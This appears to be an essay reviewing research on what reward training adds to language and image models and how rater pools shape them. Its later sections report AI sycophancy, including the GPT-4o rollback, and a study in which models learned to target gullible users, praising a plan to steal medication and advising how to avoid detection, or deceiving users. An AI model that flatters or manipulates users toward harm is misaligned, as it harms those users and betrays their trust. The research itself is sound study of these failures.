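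In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025), raters' choices steered an image generator by changing its prompts. A rater typed a prompt of up to 12 words, and a language model wrote four longer versions of it. Stable Diffusion XL generated four pictures from each version, and the rater picked the best group of four without seeing the longer prompts. The language model then wrote new versions based on that choice, and this continued for five turns. About 100 paid raters completed more than 7,000 sessions. Nabati and colleagues used these choices and 30,000 simulated sessions to train the system that selects which prompts to try.

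Raters judged that the trained system improved its pictures from turn to turn more often than an untrained one. When they compared the final pictures, the trained system had an 85% relative advantage. It kept a 20% advantage with a different image generator, without further training. Training on simulated sessions alone made the system slightly worse than the untrained one, so the human choices evidently mattered.

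Unlike the people who bred images of shoes, these raters changed the system for later users. The image generator stayed fixed, but the part that writes its prompts learned from their choices. This meets the third condition, that what the system learns carries over to ordinary use, at least for the kind of picture people like.

Picking one group from four conveys at most 2 bits, or 10 bits over a session, while twelve words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 could convey nearly 160. The rater's opening words therefore determined most of the result, and the picks refined it. Rewording may also bring out an ability that the original prompt did not, as when small models drew blue circles only after researchers exaggerated the blue in the label. However, Nabati and colleagues measured satisfaction and did not check whether any picture was absent from the training data.

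Other recent work replaces the human raters with a scoring program. In 2025, *ImageBreeder* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf) and *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues) used evolutionary search to improve a diffusion model's pictures without retraining it. A scoring program can score far more pictures than a person can, but it can only reward what someone has taught it to recognise.

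### Tests that nobody has run

These experiments are good evidence that people can recombine what a generator has learned. Volunteers merged the hair of one face with the outline of another, and art students did something similar with paintings. None of the experiments shows people producing a wholly new kind of object, but hardly anyone tried to. The targets were shoes from a shoe generator, faces from a face generator and sofas from a sofa generator.

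A better test would ask raters to bring back something that developers had deliberately removed from a generator's training data. The handwritten 5s would be a simple place to begin. A 5 whose lower curve closes into a loop looks much like a 6, and some sloppy 5s already come close. Raters who kept picking the most closed loops might reach a convincing 6 in a model trained without any 6s, or the loops might stop closing after a few rounds. To show how much cumulative selection contributed, a second group could pick at random, and a third could choose the best from the same number of pictures that were not bred from earlier picks. This would still be an easy case, since a 6 consists of strokes that the model has already learned.

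None of these studies used hostile raters. The participants were volunteers, students, paid contractors, website visitors and the researchers themselves, and as far as anyone knows they all cooperated. With a fixed generator, a malicious user could do little beyond wasting a session or spoiling a shared population of pictures.

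## Whether reward training creates new behaviour in current models

Reward training changes the model's weights, whereas breeding pictures leaves the generator fixed. Researchers disagree about what reward training adds. The amplification view is that it only makes the base model's occasional outputs common, while the creation view is that it can also build skills the base model lacked. The support bound doesn't settle this, since it rules out almost nothing for a language model.

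Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program assigns the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. The program can score millions of attempts and rarely rewards a failed one. These experiments therefore show what reward training can do when the reward is far more reliable than one from a rater pool.

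### Giving the base model more tries

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The chance of solving a single problem at least once follows the formula given for best-of-n, with k in place of n.

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%. The trained model does far better on a single try, but the base model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. The amplification view predicts that base models will catch up like this as the number of tries grows. If the trained model stays ahead however many tries both models get, that favours the creation view.

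Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In mathematics, the trained models did better on one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, which has 272 technical problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. Tests on programming and on questions about pictures gave similar results. Their own training run raised the single-try success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries.

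The trained models also seemed to use solutions that the base models could already write. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's solutions were as probable under the base model as the base model's own typical answers. This evidence is thin, since it covers two competition problems with 16 solutions from each model. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model along the whole curve. This fits the experiment with the movie quote, in which written examples supplied what rewards could not.

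*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models question by question, because an average score can hide which problems a model starts or stops solving after training. The questions covered mathematics, logic puzzles, factual knowledge and programming. Models had between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question, and a question counted as solved if at least one try succeeded.

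| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only base model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Each trained model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of samples and not in another. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but it can't explain 48 against 175.

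The training was still useful because it raised the success rate on a single try. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of the ProRL model solved 96% on one try and its base model 12%, though both solved all of them within 2,048 tries. On leg-counting puzzles, the trained model solved 28% on one try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the trained model solved 30% and the base model 40%.

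### New skills from old ones

The ProRL models were expected to provide the strongest evidence that reward training creates new behaviour. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that sufficiently long reward training makes some problems solvable that the base model misses even under extensive sampling. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the recipe includes a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model, which lets training go further. When they retested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*, the models solved some problems that the base model missed, but failed on a larger number that it had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of tries. Four people worked on both papers, which are less opposed than their titles suggest.

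Experiments on combining skills give stronger evidence that reward training creates new behaviour. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model functions that transform strings of letters, then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying one function after another. For example, the model might know that f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, but never have seen the two used together. After the reward training, it could handle new pairs of functions and longer chains than any it had trained on. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to imitate text containing the same data had none of these effects.

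Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding the single functions made the model excellent at each one but unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, similarly found that models given reward training on each of two skills often scored above 69% on both, yet usually failed when a problem required the two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) directly compared the two kinds of training on tasks with data structures. Rewarding combined tasks greatly improved performance on those tasks and mostly preserved or improved the single skills, whereas rewarding single skills did not reliably help with combined tasks.

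The choice of training problems thus explains much of the apparent disagreement. A model learns to combine skills if its reward depends on combining them. By analogy, raters who reward clear explanations in some conversations and good jokes in others may not produce a model that explains things through jokes.

Reward training also requires the model to succeed occasionally. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with rewards on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy, because correct attempts were too rare to reinforce. When the model was first trained on worked examples of combined functions, it started at about 40%, and rewards raised this to about 50%.

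Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked for new methods of reasoning and found none. Their arithmetic problems could be solved by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each method suited a different type of problem. When the worked examples showed only one method, accuracy on longer problems levelled off at about 60% or 50% during reward training. When the examples showed both, accuracy reached at least 95%, because the model learned which method suited which problem. The examples had not shown this, since they assigned the two methods to problems at random.

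### A model with a known training history

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar so they could be sure that a skill was new. A rule might shrink the string dff to the letter b, or expand b into dff. The training data were random chains of these single steps. In the reward stage, the model received a long string and earned a reward if its chain of steps ended in the right letter. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens (words or word fragments), so the harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time.

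The model needed shortcuts that combined steps in a way the training data never did. For example, if ae can shrink to c and bc can shrink to a, then a shortcut shrinks bae directly to a. Early in the reward training, successful answers used mostly single steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and overtook single steps by about 12,500. The base model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries per problem. The trained model solved problems at both levels within 16 tries, even though its reward training had included only easier ones.

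The reward did not check whether the steps were valid, so the model could have learned to reach the right letter through invalid ones. It mostly didn't, and Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why by comparing RLVR with a simpler method that retrains the model on its own successful answers. The simpler method worked faster at first, then stalled. A successful answer may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and retraining on that answer teaches the model to repeat the step. RLVR also uses failed attempts, so it makes a step rarer if the step appears more often in them than in successful attempts at the same problem.

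The base model's training data also mattered. Shortcuts emerged readily only if that data contained runs of several shrinking steps. A model that had seen shrinking steps just as often, but less often in a row, did much worse.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on logic circuits written in invented symbols. Before the reward training, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit but hardly any that exceeded it, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. Every solution used a valid shortcut. In seven of nine cases it also correctly simplified "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, a shortcut that neither its examples nor its reward training had required.

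This is the best evidence so far that reward training creates new behaviour, because the researchers know that the shortcuts were absent from the small model's training data. The length limit makes the result look a little more dramatic than it is, because the base model might have solved many of the same problems step by step if it had been allowed longer answers. The shortcuts are also new combinations of steps the model could already perform, so the experiment is not evidence that rewards can create the basic steps.

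Studies of models' internals have produced conflicting evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link with reasoning was near zero early in reward training and clearly positive by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour that the training built from scratch, but the features could have existed in the base model and only later become useful for reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward training changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right.

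### How many pictures is the training worth?

Bhatnagar made a similar comparison for image generators, asking how many pictures from a base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, are worth one picture from its reward-trained version. The reward came from an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture, which checked whether the objects' number, colours and positions matched the prompt.

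Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts: 258 asked for harder combinations of objects that the detector could recognise, such as three books and four bottles, and 140 used everyday objects that it could not. A picture counted as correct only if two automatic judges, both different from the reward, approved it. With one picture per prompt, the base model was correct on 41.2% of prompts and the trained model on 68.0%. To match the trained model's success rate, the base model needed about 7.5 pictures per prompt (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0), assuming a perfect picker chose the best one.

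Three people who had no part in designing the study then judged pictures for every prompt without knowing which model had made them. In one check, they looked at up to eight pictures per prompt from the base model, stopping at the first correct one. They found a correct picture for 79.1% of the prompts, the same share as when they judged a single picture per prompt from the trained model. By human judgment, too, one picture from the trained model was therefore about as likely to be correct as at least one of eight from the base model.

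This average combines prompts that specify a position with prompts that don't. On the 319 that don't, people needed only about three pictures from the base model to match one from the trained model. On the 79 that do, such as a crown to the right of a sunflower, people found a correct picture among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while a single picture from the trained model was correct for 92%. The base model also caught up less well when the best picture was not always chosen. When an AI model that reads pictures chose one of 16 base pictures, people still found the trained model ahead by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another, again because of the position prompts.

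Of the 20 prompts that only the trained model solved in 128 tries, 13 specified a position, which fits the same pattern. (The base model alone solved three others.) Eight of the ten that remained unsolved after 1,024 tries combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

Bhatnagar's data can also be used to test the exponential tilt, which would raise the odds of a correct picture by the same factor for every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied between prompts, and 69% of that variation could not be explained by chance. The gains tended to be larger where the base model was weaker. Real training evidently did more than reweight every prompt's pictures by a fixed factor.

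The change seems to be in layout, which an image generator sets early. When Bhatnagar used the trained model for only the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model for the rest, 89% of the improvement remained. The reverse order kept only 30%.

For most prompts, the training amplified what the base model could already draw. For unusual layouts, it came closer to creating a new ability. Nobody knows whether Stable Diffusion's training data contained a green laptop beside a pink pizza. Pass@k doesn't show what was absent from the data, because it only compares a trained model with its base model.

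### What pass@k cannot settle

With enough tries, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would hit the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time, and within 8,192 tries almost always. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the questions it solved least often. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions from a set of easy school problems, and for five of six from the AIME. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain their main result, though six questions are very few. Guessing is a greater worry at the thousands of tries that Wu and colleagues allowed. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, gave similar results.

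The number of attempts allowed, k, also matters. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 tries has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and would then look incapable of solving it. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually produce any solution, so every skill would seem to have been present in the base model already. A claim that the base model "cannot" solve a problem therefore means only that it was not seen to do so in the number of attempts tested.

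The distinction between creating behaviour and amplifying it is blurry for long solutions. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it produces the whole solution about once in 10¹⁵ tries. If training raises its reliability on each step to 99%, it solves the problem on the first try about 60% of the time. This would count as a new ability under pass@k at any practical k, even though the model could already do every step. Whether to call it creation or amplification is partly a matter of definition, but the solution is new for someone who wants to know what a model will do after training.

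Pass@k can also miss new skills. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training usually samples only about eight tries per problem. A model that succeeds in one of eight tries is practically certain to succeed in 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. It still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which hurts its performance on other problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 passes raised its average single-try score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same run, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

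Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is surprising because, with no correct answers to reinforce, training can only make the wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 16 of 30 problems to 19, but by at most 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks. The method seems to have prevented losses more than it added abilities.

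*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that reward training is safest on problems the base model already solves fairly often, and that it can make the model less likely to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. In the puzzle experiment, rewards also made the rare switch to the hammer even less common.

Results may differ between studies partly because the models had learned different things before reward training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied rewards to a model not yet trained on worked solutions, and both its single-try score and its pass@32 improved. The paper suggests that reward training seems to add little in other studies because their models had already seen solutions to the same questions. Yuan and colleagues likewise argue that the pessimistic results hold only on tasks where the base model already does well.

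Examining the solutions themselves is a better test than pass@k, which shows only whether the model reached the right answer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) did this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using a game in which the model must combine given numbers into a formula that reaches a target. They sorted the formulas by structure and found that the trained model succeeded with structures absent from its training. It learned balanced formulas before deeply nested ones, and some nested types remained unreliable.

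### New theorems and reliable judges

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had been open problems, so no training document contained the proofs. The proofs were absent from the training data in a much stronger sense than an ordinary new sentence is, even if each step uses a familiar technique. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reward training, because these systems combine it with what the model learned from text, long searches and sometimes human guidance, and readers can't tell from a finished proof how much each contributed.

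Mathematics also has an unusually good way to judge proofs. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but confident prose does not affect the checker's result, and its accuracy does not drop over a long proof.

Rater errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose one attempted proof in a million is correct. A checker that accepts no wrong proofs will pick out that one. A rater who approves 1% of wrong proofs will approve about 10,000 of them for every correct one, and training on these approvals would mostly reinforce mistakes. Results from RLVR therefore do not transfer directly to training on human preferences.

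Selection can make a judge's errors worse because it favours mistakes the judge misses. In Bhatnagar's first human check, an AI judge that reads pictures approved 19% of the trained model's wrong pictures, but 35% of the wrong pictures that a similar AI model had picked from 16 candidates. The judge's ratings therefore showed no gap between the two methods, while human ratings showed a gap of 5.5 points. The usual remedy is to collect fresh human ratings between rounds of training, but Dandapanthula and colleagues note that each round then needs new labels and another training run.

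Raters can be very reliable when success is easy to see. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures, since they only had to make judgements like whether the laptop was to the left of the pizza. Raters could probably guide a model to new layouts like these without a program's help. They are much less reliable on a long proof or a medical claim that they cannot check, and for tone or style there may be no correct answer. Unlike a proof checker, they can also approve a false statement on purpose.

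## What an unrepresentative group of raters does to a model

Who the raters are matters a great deal when they judge political answers, tone or offensive language, but hardly at all when they check the layout of a picture. A rater pool is unrepresentative only relative to another group, such as the model's users, the general public, or people who know enough to judge the answer. A hundred programmers may represent the users of a coding assistant well but the public badly. A random sample of the public would be a poor choice for checking drug doses.

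### Whom the raters stand in for

Coyne argues that the right pool of raters depends on their role, which developers seldom spell out. When raters apply the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide, the best raters are those who predict its verdicts most accurately, and they don't need to resemble anyone else. OpenAI largely treated the raters for InstructGPT this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one test for applicants was how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft threshold.

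Raters can also supply evidence. They need medical knowledge to judge whether a dose is correct. A representative sample of a community is the obvious choice for judging whether that community would find a word offensive. To find out whom an answer might harm, Coyne recommends a diverse pool, even if its proportions do not match the population's, because people often notice dangers to themselves that outsiders miss.

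In a third role, raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave. Whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy may have no answer that everyone could accept. Coyne suggests letting a randomly chosen, representative pool of raters decide, like a small legislature. A developer that gives raters this role should not dismiss them for disagreeing with it or with one another.

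Coyne finds that developers often mix these roles. For example, OpenAI asked its raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. A pool of raters can therefore look unrepresentative partly because its members were answering different questions.

### How a minority's votes add up

Reward models usually convert the gap between two answers' rewards into a predicted preference with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

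P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the developer pools everyone's votes and A wins a share p of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of that share:

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

Ideal RLHF then multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), which equals (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose that 10% of raters always favour a certain kind of output. What happens to it depends mostly on the other 90%. If they are indifferent, they choose it half the time, so its pooled win rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. The table shows this case and three others, with β = 0.05.

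| How often the other 90% choose the output | Pooled win rate | Reward gap | Effect on its odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | multiplied by 55 |
| 44.4% | 50% | 0 | none |
| 40% | 46% | −0.16 | divided by 25 |
| 5% | 14.5% | −1.77 | divided by 2.6 quadrillion |

A tenth of the pool therefore gets its way unless the others favour the alternative more than about 56% of the time. Raters who click at random because they cannot tell two answers apart count as indifferent, and so do raters who judge only spelling and fluency when the answers differ in something else. But the minority's effect also depends on how often the model already produces the output. Multiplying the odds of an output by 55 raises it from 10% of answers to 86%, but raises a one-in-a-million output only to 55 in a million.

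The majority also has no influence on topics it never sees, so a pool that is representative overall can be very unrepresentative on particular subjects. If the same 10% of raters cast nine in ten of the votes on a specialised subject, and everyone else still rejects the output 95% of the time, the output's pooled win rate on that subject is 90.5% and the gap is 2.25.

Taking a majority vote on each pair magnifies small differences in preference. If the developer asks 101 randomly chosen raters about every pair and records only the winner, an output that individual raters choose 55% of the time wins the majority vote about 84% of the time. The reward gap is then about 1.7 instead of 0.20. Coyne recommends recording the percentage of raters who chose each output when the aim is to learn what a population prefers.

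### Opinions

The best-known evidence that human feedback can shift a model's opinions is in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The study gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The score is 1 if the two sets of answers match exactly and falls as they move apart on the scale of options. If everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

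These are the scores for two models trained only on internet text and two that their developers had also tuned with human feedback:

| Group | OpenAI, text only | OpenAI, tuned | AI21 Labs, text only | AI21 Labs, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
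| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

The opinions expressed by the OpenAI model trained only on text were closer to those of poorer people than richer people. The tuned model's opinions were closer to those of richer people, and closest to those of liberals. AI21's tuned model showed no such reversal between income groups, so feedback does not always shift opinions in this direction.

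Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the raters described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and the models matched people of that age poorly. The resemblance is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. The company also selected its InstructGPT raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, which makes it hard to separate the raters' opinions from the developer's.

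The tuned OpenAI model moved away from every group in the table, including liberals. On most questions it gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, whereas members of real groups disagree. Its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues compare to a caricature. Pooling raters' preferences may explain this. If 60% of raters prefer one of two equally common answers, ideal training at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the model then gives it 99.97% of the time. Even a representative pool of raters would therefore produce a model that almost never expresses the minority view.

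Survey scores are also easy to misread. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that all the models it tested gave answers closer to uniformly random choices than to any demographic group's answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly can therefore score fairly well without reflecting anyone's opinions. Some of the drop in scores after tuning may come from the model no longer answering almost at random.

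*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examined reward models directly and found that they consistently favour the opinions of some social groups over those of others. However, how closely they matched people's opinions varied more between reward models than between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested the effect of raters more directly by training models on feedback from different social groups, with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. It concludes that the mix of raters and the technical design of the training jointly determine how the model behaves. Changing the raters alone may therefore have less effect than expected.

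### Overused words

Chatbots became known for words such as "delve" and "intricate", and human feedback is a plausible cause. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had learned only from text, and the other had also gone through preference training and other tuning. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the untuned version's text and 125 times in the tuned version's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, but 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the sample, so the size of that increase is very uncertain. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the untuned one did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had.

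Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the overused words. After the researchers excluded careless participants, about 4,000 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the abstract with more of these words.

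Training can enlarge this small preference. A win rate of 52.4% gives a reward gap of 0.096, and at β = 0.05 ideal training would multiply the odds of the wordier version over the other by about seven. "Nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation, because abstracts containing it won only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they had not planned this comparison. The wordier abstracts may also have differed in sentence structure or style.

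The experiment included no comparison group from, say, the United States or Britain, so it does not show that a different rater pool would have avoided the problem. An earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), recruited 201 people in India and also had no comparison group. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English, but Juzek and Ward say follow-up work has not supported this. The raters' youth is another possible explanation, because almost all of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Or people skimming unfamiliar text for pay may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case raters from anywhere might do the same.

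### Flattery

Raters can also share a bias with the model's users, and then a more representative pool would not remove it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, may be such a case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. If the base model agrees in a share a of its answers, ideal RLHF changes that share by

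a · (1 − a) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, if the base model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.20 higher than every correction, the share rises to about 93% at β = 0.05.

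The bias of the reward model comes from the raters. When β is large, so that training changes the model only a little, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers determines whether agreement becomes more common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap is an average of log-odds, so the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. A few corrections that raters find overwhelmingly better can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time but loses to the tenth, an unusually clear one, 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so training would make agreement a little rarer.

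Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or doubts about a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

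It is less clear why raters would reward agreement with a falsehood. They may find it polite or supportive, or they may hold the same false belief. If shared beliefs largely explain it, the problem should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept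 sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

Before the release, a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and followed the users' judgement. The group may have been an adequate sample of ChatGPT's users, but a click just after an answer records how the answer felt at that moment and reveals little about whether the advice was good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

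### Manipulating the users who reward it

If a model can tell who will rate its answer, it can learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and used another copy to play most of the users and rate the answers. In each round, they took the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the model on both, and collected new conversations with the updated model.

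In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people struggling with gambling, drugs, theft or violence. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

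The researchers then had only 2% of the users reward this kind of encouragement. A note at the start of each conversation described the user, and for the 2% it suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Pooling votes would normally prevent a small group of raters from steering the model. If 2% of raters always favour an output, the other 98% need to choose the alternative only slightly more than 51% of the time to cancel their votes. But here each user rated only their own conversations, so the 2% were the only raters on prompts describing a gullible user. Selecting training examples may also have given them extra weight. If their conversations received the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-up examples, since 2% is nearly a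 third of the one sixteenth selected. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

The model could tell the two groups of users apart even when their descriptions did not mention gullibility. In one version, half the users rewarded encouragement and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, which was red instead of blue. The model learned to encourage only the users who liked red. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, it had to judge from the rest of the conversation and made many more mistakes, acting harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and in 20% of those with users who didn't.

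Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, though the resulting models looked safer on standard tests. Another remedy used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a ticket-booking task where the booking software always failed, this stopped the trained model from lying to users that their booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead. The second model often failed to recognise this as a problem.

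All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which is plausible. The larger Gemma 2 models they tried, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. It is unknown how often this happens with commercial chatbots.

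### Whether the manipulation was new

The starting model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations where users asked for advice on risky choices. Training could reinforce only answers that the model itself produced, so harmful answers, or at least steps towards them, must have appeared in its samples. The therapist might first have been a little too sympathetic about a user's gambling. Users' rewards for sympathy would then have made it more common, until stronger encouragement appeared. Williams and colleagues report that the behaviour became more extreme over the rounds, which looks like cumulative selection.

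One attempt at prevention suggests that the model also went beyond its training examples. A second AI model removed the conversations it flagged as harmful, and the remaining therapy and politics examples were mostly borderline. The trained model still learned to give clearly harmful answers. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment, a model learned to use the hammer on an obstacle where it had never tried it. Some therapy models also behaved harmfully in conversations quite unlike their training.

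The content was probably not new to Llama. Plenty of people encourage gambling or make excuses for theft in web text, and Llama had presumably learned from such text before its safety training made this behaviour rare. The rule for choosing victims is more likely to have been missing from the data. It is hard to imagine any text from which a model could learn that people who like red want encouragement to steal and people who like blue do not. That information came from the raters, as the code of the safe did.

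Nobody has measured how often the original model would have produced the worst answers in, for example, 100,000 attempts, so it is hard to tell how much training had to change it. Amplification is enough to explain the results for opinions, vocabulary and ordinary flattery. The untuned Llama already had "nuanced" in its vocabulary, and models trained only on text can already express liberal views. Training only made the models show these dispositions more consistently.

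### Broader pools, disagreement and separate groups

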